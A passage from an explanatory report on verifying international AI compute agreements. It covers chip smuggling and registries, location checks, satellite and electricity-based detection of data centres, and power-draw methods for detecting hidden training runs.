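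Court cases give firmer evidence about smaller amounts. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American maker of AI servers. The charges are still allegations, but if they are true, chips were smuggled by people at a company that a registry would rely on for honest transfer reports. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. This inconveniences a smuggler's customer but does not reveal where the machines are.

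A report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted chips to develop its AI model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model describes training on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, to satisfy the export rules of the time. Nvidia said in 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired its H800s lawfully.

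Part of the dispute is about when the chips were acquired. The United States restricted exports of the H800 in October 2023, but an H800 bought legally that summer would look identical in a rack to one smuggled in that winter. A registry that recorded each sale could be used to distinguish them, though not to determine whether DeepSeek also had other chips that it never mentioned.

### Checking where a chip is

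Relabelling works because a serial number on a metal case proves very little. Location verification replaces the label with a test of the chip itself. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends a signal over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

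Suppose a chip is meant to be in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. If the signed reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away, so it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km from Singapore. Satellite navigation could not replace this check, because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, since a smuggler cannot speed up a signal. Another computer near the landmark could answer for the chip only if the smuggler had extracted the chip's key. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in China or the signal may have taken a roundabout route through a congested network. The test is also weak near borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to exclude a Chinese site,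 and ordinary network delays could easily take that long.

Even a perfect result gives only the region where a chip is, not the building, the work the chip is doing or who is renting it from abroad. If a chip doesn't reply, its owner may have smuggled it, switched it off, put it in storage or connected it to a private network for security reasons.

The method would improve the chip balance more than it would help inspectors find a site. Each reply would confirm that chip's entry, so the closing count could happen daily and almost automatically, and inspectors could concentrate on the chips that didn't reply. But chips that were in private hands before the scheme began would reply only if their owners installed the necessary software, and the owner of a hidden cluster would have a strong reason not to.

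### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own scheme

The United States has come close to requiring checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a revised version in March 2026. By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports.

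In early December the Act was still not law, and the White House had not endorsed it. The scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive had given it new momentum, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple of the pending chip measures passing at up to 65%.

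The committee's version of the Act is looser than the location-tracking law that supporters often describe. It would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and the Commerce Department could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Under the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the Act's passage. The original bill allowed 180 days. Timed signals and periodic audits at the buyer's premises would both qualify. Exporters would also have to tell the government when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

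Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move the evidence beforehand. Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled visits with short-notice ones for that reason. For a chip balance, the most important weakness is in Section 6(c), which would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip but would not require it to. Without that record, the Act would produce separate compliance checks and no total to compare them with. Even that record would omit chips that stayed in the United States.

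Two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, wrote to Congress in July 2025 to oppose the bill's "burdensome" tracking rules and ask for a study of whether they were feasible. Critics also argue that changes to a chip's design take two or three years, and that foreign customers will avoid hardware that reports to the US government. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Its author voted for that law as a congressman and now believes it helped foreign manufacturers, who began to advertise satellites without American parts.

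The technical objections look weaker than the commercial one. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, points to Nvidia documents showing that the necessary keys are already in its processors. The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. IAPS estimates that a software update could cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months, and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, a small sum for this industry.

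Customers' distrust is harder to address. Timed signals need neither a remote shut-off switch nor access to a customer's data, but buyers who fear American surveillance may still distrust chips that use them. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia has since weakened the case that location checks are impractical by adopting them. On 30 November 2026 it began requiring "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence program. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the program was previously optional and estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will physically inspect chips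 after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

The scheme so far covers a little over 100,000 chips, about as many as the imagined building holds and roughly 0.5% of the world's stock. Customers install the program on their own servers, so it works best for tracking companies that cooperate. According to Nvidia's technical description, the program's cryptographic identity check works only on the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. H100s, older chips that a hidden site might well contain, can run the program but not the check. The results also go to Nvidia, which loses sales when it finds a customer cheating, so a rival government would want to see the records for itself.

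Whistleblowers might help with the chips that no program reports on. The Senate has passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of any fines that result from their evidence, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A fine of $100 million would earn an informant at least $10 million, which would give a warehouse manager who notices false labels a strong incentive to report them.

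### Chips that an American registry would not see

None of these measures applies to chips designed and made in China. According to the Townhall article, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The article names no source and its author is arguing against export controls, so the figure needs some caution. Each Huawei chip also amounts to fewer H100-equivalents than one of Nvidia's best current chips. But if the figure is even roughly right, Huawei delivered enough hardware in six months for several clusters the size of the imagined building.

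Epoch AI's ownership data includes Huawei but not smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, so its figure of 1.12 million for China is probably too low for the end of 2025 and is certainly out of date now. A registry that covered Chinese production would need reports from Chinese factories and memory suppliers, with inspectors to check them, and Beijing could provide those only as part of an agreement. Until then, a Chinese site could run 100,000 Huawei chips without causing any discrepancy in the American registry, even if that registry were completely accurate.

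## Finding undeclared sites by satellite and electricity use

An American chip registry might not reveal a Chinese site full of Huawei chips, but the site would still need a large building, a power supply and cooling equipment. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site that draws 130 MW has to release about 130 MW of heat into the surrounding air or water. The cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

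Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute finds and measures data centres, mostly from public sources. Its researchers start with news and permits, look for the site in satellite images, and estimate its computing capacity from the visible cooling equipment.

### From a news report to an address

The search usually begins with a lead, such as a company announcement, a local news story or a social media post. In one case, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it because they matched those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance while looking for Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park.

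Permits can give a site's exact address and a rough idea of its size. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and the owner normally needs an air quality permit that lists them. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup. Some permit applications also include blueprints and the owner's name.

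The company name on a permit may not reveal who is building a data centre. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, reports that American developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with one called Wildcat LLC. An unknown company with a permit for dozens of generators is therefore not unusual. The United States also has no public list of planned data centres, so a searcher has to go through local databases, and some authorities don't put permits online.

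Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten metres per pixel, enough to reveal cleared land and new roofs. An analyst who spots a possible data centre then buys a sharper image and looks for three features that warehouses and factories rarely have together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of rectangular generators along the walls, and a substation where the power comes in. Individual fans are visible only in images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

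All this is much harder without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown ones, because even very large data centres can look generic. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, photographing a country the size of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but its analysts would still have to pick out the data centres from the other large buildings.

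### Estimating capacity from the cooling equipment

Suppose the search has turned up the imagined building, and a sharp image shows four cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI has used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how capacity depends on the number and size of the fans. For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, seven towers of this kind came to 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each, and a permit gave almost exactly the same capacity. Four towers could therefore remove about 120 MW of heat. Two more formulas convert that into electricity:

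IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the most power the computers and their network can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and 1.4 for others. With a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the building would have about 109 MW of IT power and 131 MW in total.

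The number of chips depends on which ones the owner bought. When Epoch AI doesn't know, it looks at what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened, which is impossible if the owner is unknown. By Epoch AI's current figures, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, while Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 790. At those ratios, 109 MW could power between 86,000 and 135,000 H100-equivalents.

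The cooling estimate is also uncertain. Going by product specifications, the true capacity could be half or twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI reports smaller errors in practice, with the model's results between 77% and 118% of other estimates where those were available. But the researchers had already adjusted the model to fit those same estimates, which makes this a weaker test. They also calculate that 80% of their IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the imagined building, that gives a range of 78 to 153 MW, or roughly 60,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents once the uncertainty about chips is included.

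Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers. The two need different formulas, and the wrong one gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, so the model does not cover them, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

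Comparing several sources helps. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power capacity of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. An investigator looking at an undeclared site would have no company statements and perhaps no permit, so would rely more on the cooling estimate. Metered electricity use would usually be lower than that estimate, because data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average. A 131 MW site might average only 79 to 105 MW.

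An ordinary photograph can't show whether the equipment is running, but a thermal image sometimes can. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images from space, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, which it says reveals activity in the cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). The site is a bitcoin mine, and a mine gives off about as much heat as an AI cluster of the same size, so the amount of heat can show that a building is using a lot of power but not which of the two it is.

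### How much the public search has found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Late that month, the database listed 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts, more than New York City's peak demand. The earlier dataset used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* captured 10% to 20% of capacity in 2025.

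The 45% is not the chance of finding an undeclared site, because most of the listed sites have owners who announced them, applied for permits or attracted press coverage. The missing sites may not be secret either. The database mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest, and covers the United States much better than other countries. Epoch AI acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. For anyone looking for unexplained compute use, the database is more useful as a list of known sites to rule out than as a measure of how well a search would work.

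### When the images contradict the paperwork

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of two sites with official claims about them. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had started building a 100 MW site in Ajman. An image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, so that claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows bare ground where part of the foundation should have been, and the steel appears to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but the site's opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

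An earlier image of Ajman, from May 2024, is more relevant to a search for undeclared sites. Taken five months before the announcement, it shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units. Anyone examining it then could have seen that construction was starting, but not what the building was for.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Images also made it possible to estimate the site's power supply. One new substation was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's later figures were consistent with this estimate.

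The Colossus case is closer to what treaty inspectors would look for, which is hardware beyond what an owner has declared. It was also an easy case, because the site's location was well known and a permit showed how many turbines to expect.

Turbines can also show up in air pollution data. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO satellite instrument, which takes hourly readings across the mainland United States, to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. Emissions rose as the plant started up and reached levels far above those expected from its permit. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so it can't pick out a single building, and any gas-fired power station emits the same pollutants. TEMPO data could still direct analysts to an area where someone is generating much more power than the permits account for.

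### Why detection gets harder below 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what each method could detect at sites of four sizes, assuming roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Their dividing line of 10 MW comes from one small test of a program that analyzes satellite images. They explain it by differences in cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water-cooled plants make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites use the same air conditioning as other businesses.

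| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Prospects of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling plant on an industrial scale | Good; hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tower arrays or large chillers beside a small building | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much poorer |
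| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinctive sign |

A building for 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But the country has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that 3% is still more than 100,000. To tell the site apart from these, an analyst also has to notice that its towers are far larger than the small rooftop units most of them have.

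A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents might have a few chillers on its roof, and one with 100 would fit inside a 12-metre container. Sites of the smallest size use the kind of packaged air-conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but they too can photograph only the outside, and a country can bar them from its airspace.

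Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote the program behind the 10 MW threshold and published it in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the test sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are not much evidence, and with no example between 3.2 and 10 MW, it is unclear from the test where in that range the program begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many sites above 10 MW they tested, so it is also unclear how much weight the perfect score deserves. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres, which anyone planning a wide search would need to know. If it wrongly flagged 1% of large buildings, searching a region with 100,000 of them would produce 1,000 false leads.

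### What an electricity company can see

Electricity records could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, but a busy cluster runs around the clock. So a utility could search its records for customers whose demand is large and nearly constant, without knowing anything about the buildings.

Many lawful customers fit that description. The estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide dates from 2023 and was probably too low even then, because it missed many sites in China and many that companies run for themselves. The AI construction boom has since added more. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each and enough in total for 78 buildings like the imagined one. Smelters, chip factories, paper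 mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also run day and night.

At 10 MW and above, a government could probably find undeclared sites by elimination. It would list every large, steady load, cross off the declared data centres, mines and factories, and inspect whatever remained. The list gets much longer as the threshold falls. At 1 MW it would include hotels, supermarkets and cold stores. At 100 kW, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are millions of comparable American customers, too many to check one by one.

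Satellite images can shorten the list because the two methods tend to produce different false positives. A paper mill has a steady load but doesn't look like a data centre from above. A shopping centre may have large chillers on its roof, but its electricity demand falls after closing time. A building with both the cooling equipment and the constant load is a much better candidate than one with either alone, although it could still be a cryptocurrency mine.

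The utility's records also omit power that a site generates for itself. Colossus 2 started up on gas turbines, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that American policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make this normal. Epoch AI notes that nearly all such sites eventually connect to the grid. Until then, a lawful site with its own power plant may appear in the utility's records as a small customer or not at all, and a search would have to rely on images, air permits and fuel supplies.

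### What governments collect

Governments differ in how much of this information they can demand. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report on their energy use. This threshold is a twentieth of the size below which satellite detection becomes doubtful. But the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, so a classified military cluster would not have to report.

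American data has been patchier. In early 2024 the EIA began a compulsory survey of electricity use by cryptocurrency miners, but it dropped the survey after an industry group and a mining company sued. The agency identified the 137 mines by other means. Individual utilities have far more information than the national statistics show, such as the Memphis utility's figures for each Colossus substation, but a national search would have to combine the records of a great many companies.

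State-owned companies run China's grid, so the Chinese government could obtain the meter readings for any site connected to it. An outside government would need an agreement giving it access to the readings, and would then have to trust that they were complete.

Someone breaking an agreement could leave a site out of their reports, but reporting rules still help by accounting for everyone else's sites. If European operators above 500 kW report honestly, a utility that finds a steady 10 MW load with no matching report can ask that customer what the power is for.

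### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect, but researchers disagree about how much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are more optimistic about detecting large sites, think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. They reason that no hidden cluster can be much larger than about a million chips, the number without a traceable owner. They acknowledge that concealment has been little studied, so these are judgements rather than measured detection rates.

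*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more doubtful, saying that inspections and similar methods would probably work poorly against well-hidden data centres with strong security. It describes satellite and infrared images mainly as a way to help choose which suspicious sites to inspect, and suggests checking the records of companies that supply other specialised data centre equipment.

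Scher and Thiergart recommend watching both data centres and chips, but would put most of the effort into tracking chips. They expect this to be more reliable, partly because a violator could spread training over many sites. Their pessimism about finding sites makes sense because they assume the violator is a well-resourced government that controls its own territory. A private company would find it harder to hide a large site from local officials, its electricity supplier and its own builders.

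Slow construction helps searchers to some extent. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from plan to operation, and satellites can photograph the site repeatedly while it is being built. If each monthly search had an independent 5% chance of spotting it, the chance over two years would be about 71%. But the searches would not really be independent, because an analyst who mistook the building for a warehouse one month would probably do so again the next. The true chance could therefore be much closer to 5%.

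## Telling training from other work by its power draw

Suppose a search has found the imagined building and shown that it is full of AI chips. The building might draw 130 MW whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. But training makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, and four studies from 2026 test whether a sensor can use such patterns to distinguish training from other work.

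### Why the total says little

Electricity use is a poor measure of computation because chips spend different amounts of energy on different operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, break down a site's consumption like this:

total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

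A meter measures only total power draw. On Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, the measured energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference comes from the precision of the numbers, since multiplying short numbers takes much less energy than multiplying long ones. Even at the same precision, the energy per operation varied twofold depending on the values being multiplied.

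They then calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, which is the most work the machine could do in the same period at the declared precision. The figure can exceed one because the chip runs faster at lower precision. The worst case assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat, but a schedule they constructed would still hide at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. With the strictest extra checks, which include rerunning the declared work, the upper limit falls to 0.059 times the declared capacity.

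If that last figure also held for 100,000 H100s, the undetected remainder would be 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in two days and 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 days. Even with every extra check, measuring total power use could therefore miss a violation of the stricter treaty proposals.

### Where the rhythm comes from

Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the chips process separate batches of data at high power, then exchange results at lower power. None of them can begin the next step until the exchange is finished, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. In inference, requests arrive and finish at different times, so the chips' power draw doesn't rise and fall in unison.

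*EasyRider* (2026), a paper on protecting power equipment from these swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models a smaller drop of about 30%, which would be about 39 MW at the imagined building. It also cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second.

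### How a tracker follows a drifting rhythm

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could pick up this rhythm. They had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated a data centre using Ko and Zhu's model of training. One large training run used 90% of the AI computing power, and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. In a second simulation, they replaced the large run with inference, the work the data centre's operator had declared. They then tried to tell the two simulations apart from five minutes of readings.

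The comparison is a fairly hard test, because the simulated inference fluctuates more strongly than training in the relevant range. But inference spreads its fluctuations over many frequencies, while training concentrates them around one.

The obvious method is to look for a spike at a single frequency in the power draw. This detected 98% of training runs when their pace was steady, but only 59% when it typically varied by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23% when it varied by 0.4. Real runs vary because every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated processor or a congested network link can slow an entire run for seconds to hours. The spike then spreads across neighbouring frequencies.

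Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method that researchers use to follow drifting signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data:

1. Divide the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the frame's median.
3. Choose one frequency per frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.
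4. Report training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of the inference recordings exceed.

The score is:

score = (sum of log strengths along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

Each move to a neighbouring frequency subtracts one point from a path's score, so a path can follow a strong, drifting signal but gains little by jumping between random peaks. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, because at each frame it keeps only the best route to each frequency.

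When the operator did not try to hide, the tracker detected every run with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second. At the largest drift tested, 1.5 cycles per second, it detected 96% of runs.

### What the meter has to do

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%, because a cycle that lasts about a second needs more than one reading to show up. Averaging over a full second lowered the rate to 32%, because it blends the high-power and low-power phases. A utility's hourly records would not show the cycle at all. If the meter has a sharp filter to remove fast signals, it needs about 3.4 readings a second.

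These are modest requirements for an electrical instrument. Keeping the meter out of the operator's control is harder. Inspectors would have to own it, choose its settings and be able to detect tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among unsolved engineering problems.

### What disguise costs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm, and the tracker still detected training despite most of them. The most effective one hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. But a large run lasts for weeks, so inspectors can combine the evidence from many windows. They would have to do this even without any disguise, because a 1% false-alarm rate per window means about three false alarms a day at a single site.

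To combine the windows, Kimpson and colleagues first work out *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that score at least as high as the new one. They convert it into a measure of evidence:

evidence = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The rule multiplies the results from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window in the top 1% multiplies the product by 5, and an average one by about 0.7. If an undisguised run outscored all 5,000 comparison windows each time, the alarm would sound after two windows, or ten minutes. In theory, the rule keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% per run however long inspectors watch. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it produced three false alarms.

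Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would not have caught most of the remaining 13%, because the evidence from them did not build up over time. A second disguise hid 55% of windows, but the test caught every run that used it within six hours.

The strongest disguise also made training less efficient, so the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more with tuned training settings. At 93%, the imagined building's 29-day run would take 56 days. However, the 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters and could be quite different for a frontier model. A government that wanted the model badly enough might accept using nearly twice the compute for a 13% chance of escaping detection for a day.

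### Ordinary work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating schedule, and training is not the only work that has one. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads:

- training calculations whose results the operator throws away
- calculation of a model's updates without applying them
- a repetitive program unrelated to AI
- a hardware power controller that switches up and down
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals

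The researchers gave three more elaborate classifiers the same task, and each one labelled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time. A better classifier would not solve the problem, because any classifier must give the same answer for two activities that produce the same power readings. Some of these loads could occur at honest sites. Companies test models in large batches, which may create a similar cycle. The researchers' A100 also had a power-control cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second whenever its load varied.

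Permitted training is another complication. If an agreement allowed small training runs at a site, their rhythm would also appear in the site's power draw, and the tracker cannot measure a run's size.

The rhythm may also be missing for a lawful reason. Grid operators dislike large swings in power draw, which can damage equipment, so data centres have begun to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the pulses from a region-scale training cluster. If a site uses a battery for smoothing, inspectors could put their meter between the battery and the chips, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest. An agreement would also have to make operators declare any other smoothing, since inspectors could otherwise learn little from a flat reading about whether a site was training.

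The simulation is the main reason for caution. Its training half is based on published measurements, and Ko and Zhu found that their model broadly resembled public power traces. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rate will be higher. They plan to test on real hardware with many chips but do not yet have the equipment.

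### Sensors closer to the chips

Three other studies used real chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from nine of the counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but fitted its detector only to recordings of permitted work.

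| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Main result | What it needs from the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for the whole facility, at least 2 readings a second | Simulated data centre | Detects at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | A meter outside the operator's control |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip, 1 reading a second | 1,404 runs on 9 types of chip | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false alarms | Counters that the operator cannot falsify |
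| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | Physical access to the chips |
| Kimpson | Current probe, about 200,000 readings a second | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | Detects at least 99.9% of training windows | Physical access, plus an honest recording of all declared work |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods, because accuracy reflects both missed training and false alarms, while a detection rate reflects only the misses. The tests also differed in difficulty. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on work by AI models that were new to it, whereas Kimpson used a single small model throughout.

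A probe on one chip can pick up details that disappear in a building's total power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power within each step, when the chip updates the model's weights. They tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. When the classifier had no examples of a disguise to learn from, it detected at least 99% of the runs using three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% of those using the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

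In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained their classifier to catch them. The hardest disguises were designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked, and the classifier caught 43% to 87% of training that used a version of them it hadn't seen before. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the largest test used only eight.

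The operator controls the software that reads the counters, so under an international agreement it could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chips have protected counters and a secure way to send the readings to inspectors.

Kimpson's method instead checks whether a chip is doing anything its operator has not declared. Inspectors first record the chip doing its permitted work. The detector then measures how easily random divisions of the data separate each new five-second window from those recordings, and flags windows that are unusually easy to separate. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, without having been given any examples of training.

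It raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. It raised no alarms during that half hour, but that is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour.

The recording of permitted work also has to be complete. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other errors in the recording made the detector miss hidden training without raising any alarms, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording and later test the detector by running training themselves. They would also need recordings from several days, since a detector based on a single day's recording flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

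A classifier trained elsewhere would need no local recording, but it may not transfer well. When Kimpson applied one of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings, it labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training.

Nobody has tried any of the three methods on a large cluster. Inspectors might not need a probe on every chip. If a tenth of the chips in the imagined building were secretly being used for training, 30 probes placed at random would have about a 96% chance of covering at least one of them. This sampling would work only if the operator could not move the training away from chips with probes.

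### What the method adds to a trigger

All four methods can check known data centres but cannot find hidden ones. The closest thing to an exception uses measurements that grid operators already collect. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for substations whose loads fluctuate together, as they might if several data centres were sharing a training job. Their index ranges from 1/N, when the loads at N substations are unrelated, to 1, when they move in perfect unison. For substations with equally strong links between them:

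index = (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) ÷ N

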